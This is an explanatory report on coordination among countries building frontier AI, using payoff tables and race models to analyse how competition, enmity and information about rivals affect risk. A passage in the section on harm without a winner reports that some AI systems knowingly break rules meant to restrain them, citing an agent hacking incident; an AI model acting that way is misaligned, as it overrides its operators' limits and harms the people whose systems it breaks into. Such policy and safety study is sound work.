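# Coordination between countries developing AI, and what communication channels can do

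## Which countries build advanced AI, and what a coordination problem is

International coordination on artificial intelligence is a joint effort by governments to manage the dangers of a technology that several of them are developing at once. A government can press its developers to go slowly and test carefully, but if it does so alone, a rival may overtake it. No world authority can order everyone to slow down together, so each government has to guess what the others will do or find a way to ask them.

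This report concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a panel of 40 experts warned that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel's concerns include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it, and criminals' use of AI for cyberattacks. Both kinds of harm can spread beyond the country whose company built the system.

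### The countries and what each contributes

The United States leads in building advanced AI, and China is second. US developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. On its index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Other estimates are close to that average. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives six and a half months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the gap may reach nine months. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so its figure doesn't account for unreleased models in either country.

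The American lead in computing power is larger. The United Nations panel estimated that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. That puts the ratio between the United States and China at five to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 to one. The two may have counted different things at different dates, but outsiders evidently cannot measure a country's hardware with much precision.

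The American industry is also more concentrated than the Chinese one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. The Chinese developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them let anyone download their best models. A Chinese promise of restraint would therefore have to bind many firms, and China could not recall models that people around the world had already downloaded.

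Several other countries pay for or host model developers of their own:

- France is home to Mistral AI. When France hosted the G7, the club of seven large advanced economies, in June 2026, it invited Mistral's executives along with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, recount.
- South Korea runs a state-backed contest to produce a national model. Three teams remained in August 2026 (Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research), according to the newspaper Money Today (2026), and the science ministry was considering a major restructuring because Korean models were still well short of the frontier.
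- Japan committed up to 1 trillion yen, about $6.2 billion, to a domestic model, as Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reported in July. A later estimate, in Báo Mới's *Lý do khiến chi phí dự án AI quốc gia*, raises the project's cost to 1.8 trillion yen, mostly because chips have become dearer.
- India expects a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, from the start-up Sarvam in February 2027. Its co-founder puts the cost at $150–200 million, according to Mint's *Sarvam's trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar* (2026). India still relies heavily on foreign models and imported processors, as Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* makes clear.

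Some countries matter more for the hardware they supply than for the AI models they build. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. Each holds at least 80% of its world market, as does the American chip designer Nvidia, so the American and Chinese AI industries both depend on foreign companies.

The Gulf states offer electricity and land. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a data centre cluster near Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI and other American firms. The first 200 megawatts should start up in 2026, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Iran's military named the site as a target in a video in April, a month after Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE.

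Britain is particularly strong at testing. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute and the American centre jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (CAISI, 2026).

Most countries belong to none of these groups. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mainly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

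### What governments know about their own companies

Private companies build most frontier AI, unlike nuclear weapons, which came out of state programmes. According to the United Nations panel, companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Japan is a partial exception, since its government put 387.3 billion yen into the national project in fiscal 2026, while the 44 participating firms together put in about 1 billion yen.

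Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The panel adds that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to follow the field. The United States has gone further than most. CAISI has agreements with five developers to test models before release, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access before a launch. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing, and that it is unclear whether the new access will connect to CAISI's work.

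When one government assures another that its country is developing AI carefully, it is speaking for companies whose unreleased systems it may never have examined, so the assurance can be sincere but wrong.

### Three games between two countries

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, so that all can end worse off than they need to. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, describes it with payoff tables. Take two countries, A and B. Each chooses caution, which means holding a system back until safety work is done, or speed, which means pressing on regardless. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. (Some games also have equilibria in which the players choose at random;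 they can be left aside here.)

The best-known table is the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B: caution | B: speed |
|---|---|---|
| A: caution | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A: speed | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose B is cautious. A then gets 3 from caution and 4 from speed. Suppose instead that B speeds. A gets 1 from caution and 2 from speed. Speed pays better in both cases, B reasons in the same way, and they end with 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Both countries speeding is the only equilibrium. (Strictly, this game stretches the definition of a coordination problem, since the best choice is the same whatever the other does. It belongs here because both sides still end up worse off than they need to be.)

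A promise alone doesn't change the best choice in this table, because even if A believes B's promise of caution, A still does better by speeding. Suppose, however, that A can detect a broken promise and impose a 2-point penalty on B. B's reward for speeding against a cautious A then falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets from keeping its promise. If B can do the same to A, the two countries are in effect playing a different game, in which mutual caution is an equilibrium.

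That game is the assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if the others do, but to race if it doubts they will.

| Assurance game | B: caution | B: speed |
|---|---|---|
| A: caution | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A: speed | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

It has two equilibria, both cautious and both speeding, and everyone prefers the first. What decides between them is expectation. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will be cautious, and treat the payoffs as amounts that A can average:

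- caution gives A 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- speed gives A 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Caution is the better choice for A only if *p* is above one half. If the payoff for being the only careful country falls from 1 to −5, A needs *p* to be above seven eighths. Both countries value mutual caution as much as before, but a one-in-five chance that the other will race is now enough to make each of them race.

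In an assurance game, a promise to be cautious can work without enforcement, because a country that believes the promise wants to be cautious too. But a country planning to speed would make the same promise, since it also prefers a cautious rival (a payoff of 3 instead of 2). A promise therefore helps when the listener already has some reason to think the speaker means it.

The last of the three games is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves is the "chicken".

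| Chicken | B: caution | B: speed |
|---|---|---|
| A: caution | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A: speed | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In this table, losing the race is bearable, but it is a disaster if both countries race. There are again two equilibria, but in each of them one country races and the other gives way. Mutual promises of caution do not hold, because a country that believes its rival will be careful gains by racing. Talking can still prevent the disaster by settling which country gives way. But each wants the other to do so, and therefore has a motive to announce early and loudly that it will not stop. The countries could use a communication channel to make these threats as easily as to reassure each other.

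### Which game are the countries playing?

That depends on what governments believe AI will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. The "extinction" camp expects humanity to lose control of such a system, whoever builds it. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the world order.

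The first belief produces something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each government's best outcome is to race alone and its worst is to be left behind. The second produces an assurance game, in which a government has little reason to race unless it expects its rival to race anyway and trusts its own developers to be safer. A government that half believes the first two may be in a game of chicken. Under the third belief, the stakes are closer to those of ordinary industrial rivalry.

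Two governments may also hold different beliefs. If A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the assurance game, A will speed up whatever B does. If B knows A's payoffs, it will speed up too, although it would gladly have held back if A had shared its preferences. B needs to know how A ranks the outcomes, and it can't learn that from a pledge about A's conduct.

The American debate about "pacing", which means limiting the growth of AI capability to a speed that safety work can match, already follows this pattern. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow down only as much as the American lead over China allows, because unrestrained Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

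The tables also have only two players. Turobov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that focusing on the US and China hides much cooperation elsewhere. He and his colleagues studied 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found them converging on aims such as data protection, accountability and help for workers. The objection is fair, but those aims concern how people use AI, and agreement on them does not settle how fast anyone should build the next frontier system. Formal models of races can describe how extra players complicate that choice.

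### The kinds of channel

A communication channel is any standing arrangement governments use to pass information to each other. Channels differ in who communicates and how fast messages travel, and the times below are only typical.

| Channel | Who talks | How fast | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Leaders, or duty officers on their behalf | Minutes to hours | A dangerous event under way, and what each side intends |
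| Incident notification | A named office in each government | Hours to days | A warning that an AI system has caused, or may cause, serious harm across borders |
| Regular official dialogue | Diplomats and other officials | Meetings months apart | Policies, complaints, possible agreements |
| Scientific network | Researchers and government testing institutes | Months to a year | Evidence on what AI systems can do, and ways of testing them |
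| Track II dialogue | Experts who do not officially represent their governments | Meetings months apart | Ideas that officials cannot yet raise themselves |
| Public reporting | Companies or governments, to anyone who reads | Yearly, or at each release | Safety practices, test results, past incidents |
| Verification | Inspectors, or technical instruments | Continuous, or at set intervals | Whether a country does what it has said or agreed |

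Most of the items in the table already exist for AI in some form. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, and the G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents at their June summit. The UN panel is a scientific network, as is the group of experts from universities, institutes and companies behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In Track II, a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing produced a joint call for "red lines", including that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The G7's Hiroshima process has a framework for public reporting. Verification is the least developed, though it is the only item that could deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma.

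## Why competition among several countries lowers caution

Most AI developers have several rivals, and they can take a little more care or a little less. A payoff table for two countries that choose only between caution and speed leaves out both facts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes them in a small mathematical model, which later models of AI races build on. The model shows how developers who would all prefer a safe outcome can still choose to take large risks.

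### A race with any number of teams

In the model, *n* teams, which can be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

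The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst teams can be twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If µ is near 0, the most reckless team almost always wins.

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

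Armstrong and colleagues begin with the case in which no team knows any capability, its own included. That is less odd than it sounds, because a developer may know its budget and staff but not how hard the goal is. All teams then face the same choice and settle on the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because the outcome is safe with probability *s*, and a safe outcome is worth *e* more if the success is its own. The expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
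- With probability 1/*n* the team was going to win anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The team keeps cutting precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. That happens when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least as large as *en*, cutting precautions never pays, and every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is therefore

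- 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ is less than *en*
- zero otherwise.

With µ = 2, the formula gives these risks:

| Number of teams | Risk at full enmity (*e* = 1) | Risk at half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |

Adding teams to the race raises the risk because each team has less to lose by cutting corners and just as much to gain. In a race of ten evenly matched teams, a team's own carelessness does no harm nine times out of ten, because another team wins. But cutting corners improves its chance of winning by as much as it would in a race of two. Every team reasons this way, so the winner has taken few precautions.

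Enmity and numbers enter the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity helps exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. A government could achieve something like a merger at home by holding all its companies to one safety standard. If ten companies in two countries came to act as two teams, the risk at full enmity would fall from 80% to zero. (Extra teams can lower the risk in one version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The next section takes up what rivals know.)

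The value of *e* depends on how bad a government thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. If it thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad, *e* is 0.1. With µ at 2, governments with this view would take no risks unless the race had more than 20 teams. Much of the argument over whether countries are bound to race is about how bad these two outcomes are relative to each other.

The model's teams choose once and can neither negotiate nor punish each other. They also cannot observe a rival's progress and adjust to it, as the two firms can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which the next section also covers. The model draws every team's capability from the same range, although the United States has at least five times China's computing power. It also assumes the same enmity between all teams, although the United States is more hostile to China than to Britain. *A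 Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) adds that the model doesn't explain why anyone invests in the race.

### What a race does to the pace

Competition also leaves less time for caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff" period, which runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, when the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of a catastrophe is 75%. When they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into making AI more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%.

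The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results are the figures for the common rule, which also depend on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps building up during a delay.

The companies in this model race because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and because the first to arrive wins a commercial prize. Removing only the contest for the prize would slow the companies enough to eliminate over 90% of the extra risk. That share drops to 69% if a full-speed race carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%.

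One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. A government could impose a speed limit on companies within its own country, but nobody can impose one on several countries.

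More developers would mean more danger even if they weren't rivals. Careful people disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious developer may decide for everyone. This is known as the "unilateralist's curse" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

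### The case for racing

The usual argument for racing is that if we don't build advanced AI, they will, and that would be worse. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* summarizes the argument this way before disputing it. Advanced AI here generally means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled people at nearly all mental tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

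Advocates of racing most fear the overwhelming lead, or "decisive strategic advantage", that the "dominance" camp expects. Amadori and colleagues set out the camp's reasoning. Once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than the follower's, and a gap of a few months could keep growing until nobody can close it. The leader could then develop weapons and defences that cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent.

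*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the fear of falling behind as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that strikes both countries, and this omission guarantees that conclusion.

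The second reason for racing is distrust. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and materials that outsiders can detect. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that an AI developer can copy a model instantly and could hide a training run. Even activity that outsiders can see does not always reassure them. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a lone American halt would give China an enormous advantage. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the institute cited an announcement by the head of Alibaba of a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment.

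People also lose by waiting for advanced AI if it will cure diseases and make countries richer. It may even be needed for safety, because researchers learn most from studying the strongest systems, and those systems can do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out these arguments fairly in *Against racing to AGI* before opposing them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing can itself be a safety measure. If the United States is well ahead, he said, it can use part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

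Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on several things going well. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The American government would also have to want the safety regime, but the current administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

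Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the decisive advantage exists. Perhaps no single step in capability is large enough to provide one, so the leader might need to be many steps ahead. Such a lead is hard to keep when states can steal models. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and only the fifth level can stop a determined, well-resourced state. A sudden acceleration in AI research might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would hold the advantage.

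If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also don't help much if competitive pressure keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

These replies show more convincingly that racing is risky than that restraint is safe. Advocates of racing can concede that a decisive advantage is unlikely and still not want to risk their country's independence on the chance that a rival gains one. Answering them requires comparing the risks of racing with the risks of restraint.

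### When holding back pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the comparison using a series of payoff tables for two countries. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and change one number at a time. Only the ranking of the numbers within each row matters.

| After taking into account | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
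| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The dangers of a two-sided race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is an assurance game, in which a country does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. The dangers of a two-sided race, which take up much of the paper, don't change the game. In the second row, a country still does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the third, racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. Only the final step changes this, and it assumes that countries can cooperate and gain from it, or deter each other by threatening sabotage.

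The two authors mention that human extinction may be worse than a rival's domination, which would change the tables more. A government that believed this could rank a two-sided race below holding back alone, and the second row would then become a game of chicken.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence lead to an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, and states care above all about survival, then racing to build it is extremely dangerous because it risks war between great powers as well as loss of control.

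Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad a catastrophe has to look before a state would stop out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The result depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, between the front-runner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (the loser shares all the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
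- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the benefit of a safe victory, which counts as 1
- the technological uncertainty, σ (sigma).

If a state races and wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it pauses and still wins, the risk is zero. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys, including one of over 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of control. Those answers concern AI in general and don't measure how much danger a race adds.

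In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with σ at 0.1, each has an even chance of winning if both pause. If only one pauses, the other's chance rises to 82%. The model's formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival does, and above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races.

| Two equally capable states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
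|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Loser shares some benefits (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

In the first case, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both stop without needing to trust each other. Between the two thresholds they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to stop only if it expects the other to stop too.

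When two states are unequal, the front-runner can end up pausing while the laggard races. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. By racing while the front-runner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner is better off pausing whatever the laggard does, and the laggard is better off racing. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It is a problem for any proposal that the leading country stop first and wait for others to follow.

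The model makes a pause look better than a real one would be. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence and the delay does no harm, so it leaves out the people who would lose by waiting. A higher σ, the model's uncertainty term, means that a lead, or the time saved by skipping precautions, has less effect on who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one of the two states always does.

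*C* also depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see the danger as greater, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the network of safety institutes that followed. But that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump still declaring in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins.

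Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, are more guarded. In their two-country game, cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks of speeding up exceed the advantage of being first, but the countries may still race. They think incentives will favour speed until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each knows the others see them too. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

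### More than two countries

All these games have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also simplifies the race to two players, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may take part. Based on the 2013 model, Roussel and colleagues expect that extra players would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

Dasdan lists five conditions that together trap a group of any size in a bad outcome:

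1. Several parties decide independently.
2. Each can hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
3. Pressing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
4. All would be better off if everyone held back.
5. Nobody can enforce an agreement.

He argues that frontier AI meets all five. As more parties join, each one's restraint contributes less to the common good, but its temptation to press ahead stays the same.

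Dasdan also compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which countries have partly brought under control, and finds AI harder to govern on all eight of his measures. Governments could separate civilian nuclear power from bombs to some extent by monitoring enrichment. A general-purpose AI model serves an army and a bank equally well, so countries have both military and commercial reasons to develop it. Developing AI also brings a country prestige rather than the disgrace that comes with using poison gas.

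This checklist is useful, but the other authors dispute its third condition, arguing that enough fear of a catastrophe turns the trap into an assurance game. Dasdan's claim that nobody can verify AI development is also too strong for the frontier, at least for now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the most advanced systems may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. The barriers to entry are also higher than he suggests, since only American companies, and Chinese ones some months behind them, are near the frontier.

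Fewer countries could undermine an agreement on frontier AI than are building AI. The agreement needs the United States and China first. It needs other countries as they approach the frontier, or if they would host developers trying to escape the rules.

### A race that people talk into being

Some researchers doubt that the two leading countries are racing for superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies released many leading models for anyone to download. They would expect secrecy in a real race. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of powerful chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do.

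The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation, do much of the lobbying. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restrictions on training AI with copyrighted works would damage American prospects against China.

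A false claim that countries are racing to develop AI can start a real race. In an assurance game, each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, so doubt alone is enough to start a race that neither wants. American officials who announce a race give Chinese officials a reason for that doubt, and any Chinese response then seems to prove the Americans right.

The evidence on China is too thin to support this argument, because it comes mainly from public statements and visible spending, where a secret programme would leave little trace. Alibaba's announcement also shows that at least one large Chinese company is trying to build superintelligence. Chinese companies are certainly competing with American ones, but it is unproven that the Chinese government is willing to take extreme risks to reach superintelligence first. If American policy assumes that it is, the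 Chinese government could become willing to take those risks in response.

### Harm without a winner

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers for a country that races: it may lose, it may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. They doubt that one nuclear power would attack another merely for running data centres, but they think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan and its chip factories. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the period before AGI arrives, when no government can be sure how close its rivals are.

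That ambiguity makes accidents more dangerous. Officials can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and AI-assisted warfare leaves them less time to decide. Some systems already knowingly break rules meant to restrain them. Rendall and colleagues cite a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. OpenAI published a report on the incident in August 2026. If a similar system broke into a power company's network in a rival country, the government there would see an intrusion from its adversary's territory. It would have to decide whether this was an attack or an accident, perhaps before the system's developer knew what had happened.

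Lax rules in one country weaken stricter rules elsewhere. Dasdan expects development to move to wherever the rules are laxest, since software is easier to relocate than a factory. He cites Armstrong and colleagues for this, although no team in their model can move. A strict country could then lose its developers without becoming any safer, and companies can use that prospect to argue against new rules.

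The last of these harms is the spread of dangerous models to groups that no government controls. A criminal gang doesn't need to train a frontier model if it can download one or buy a stolen copy, and better methods keep reducing the hardware needed to match an older model. Some analysts fear that AI will help such groups invent biological weapons. Openness also has a benefit. In Gan's model, companies that published every finding immediately would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. But everyone else would have access to those findings too.

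## When knowing a rival's progress lowers the danger and when it raises it

If countries take risks partly because they fear what their rivals are doing, more openness could reduce the danger, but it could also increase it. In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams give up precautions to go faster, and the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The danger rises when the teams find out.

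### Knowing who is ahead

The risk formula in the previous section covered the case where teams know nothing. The model has two more cases, in which *n* is again the number of teams, *e* the enmity between them, and µ the importance of skill compared with skipping precautions.

With private information, each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. Let *k* stand for *en* − *e* + 1. A team with capability *x* chooses the safety level *x*/*k*, or complete safety if *x* is larger than *k*. So the weak teams are the reckless ones, because they are unlikely to win and have little to lose by cutting corners. The risk of disaster is

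- 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if µ is less than *k*
- (*k*/µ)ⁿ/(*n* + 1) otherwise.

With public information, every team knows every capability. What counts then is Δ, the gap between the best team and the second best. The leader chooses the safety level Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*, and the risk is

- 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is less than *e*
- 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

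Take two teams at full enmity (*e* = 1) with µ = 2, which makes *k* equal to 2 as well:

- no information: 0%, as in the previous section
- private information: (2/2)²/3 = 33%
- public information: 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 42%.

The extra danger in the last case comes from close races. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. If the second team loses, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, because a rival's success is worth 1 − *e* and happens with probability *s*. If it wins, its expected payoff is its own safety level, so it will cut its safety as far as (1 − *e*)*s* to win, but no further. The leader stays in front only if its capability minus *s* is at least the second team's capability minus (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader ahead by 1 can choose complete safety and stay in front, while a leader ahead by 0.1 can choose only a tenth of that.

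Public information is not always the worst case. At lower enmity, it can be safer than private information if skill matters little. For two teams at half enmity, the formulas give:

| Importance of skill | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With private information, a dangerous winner must be a weak team, so all the other teams must be weak too. This becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, two teams with similar capabilities are enough to make the race dangerous, and the chance of that falls more slowly as µ grows.

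The same reasoning explains why extra teams sometimes lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. At half enmity and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. At µ = 2, where skill matters less, the same change raises the risk from 19% to 44%.

A developer learns about its own systems whether or not it tells anyone, so governments can in practice choose only between the private and the public case. That choice may matter little when many teams are racing. With five teams at full enmity and µ = 2, the earlier figure of 60% rises to 67% in both cases.

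### How much a small lead is worth

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead settles the race. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up, reduced it to two states, and added a number *m* for "decisiveness", which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by some lead, it wins with probability

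1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose two equally capable states start with the same precautions, and one drops a fifth of them, which gives it a lead of 0.2.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| *m* = 0 | 50% |
| *m* = 1 | 55% |
| *m* = 6 | 77% |
| *m* = 20 | 98% |

At *m* = 1, the state has accepted a good deal of danger to gain five percentage points. Two states that know they are level have little reason to do this, so close races, which are dangerous in the 2013 model, are fairly safe here.

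Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases of no information, private information (each state knows only its own capability) and public information. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart take fewer risks, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up, but states that discover they are close cut precautions. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (*m*). With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information below about *m* = 6 and more dangerous above it. As *m* approaches zero, no state takes risks in any of the three cases. Having no information is never worse than having private information.

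The paper illustrates this with four episodes:

- In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four.
- The Sputnik satellite was a real demonstration of Soviet progress, also in 1957. It showed that the two countries were close, and the United States launched a satellite of its own four months later.
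- South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, and no race followed.
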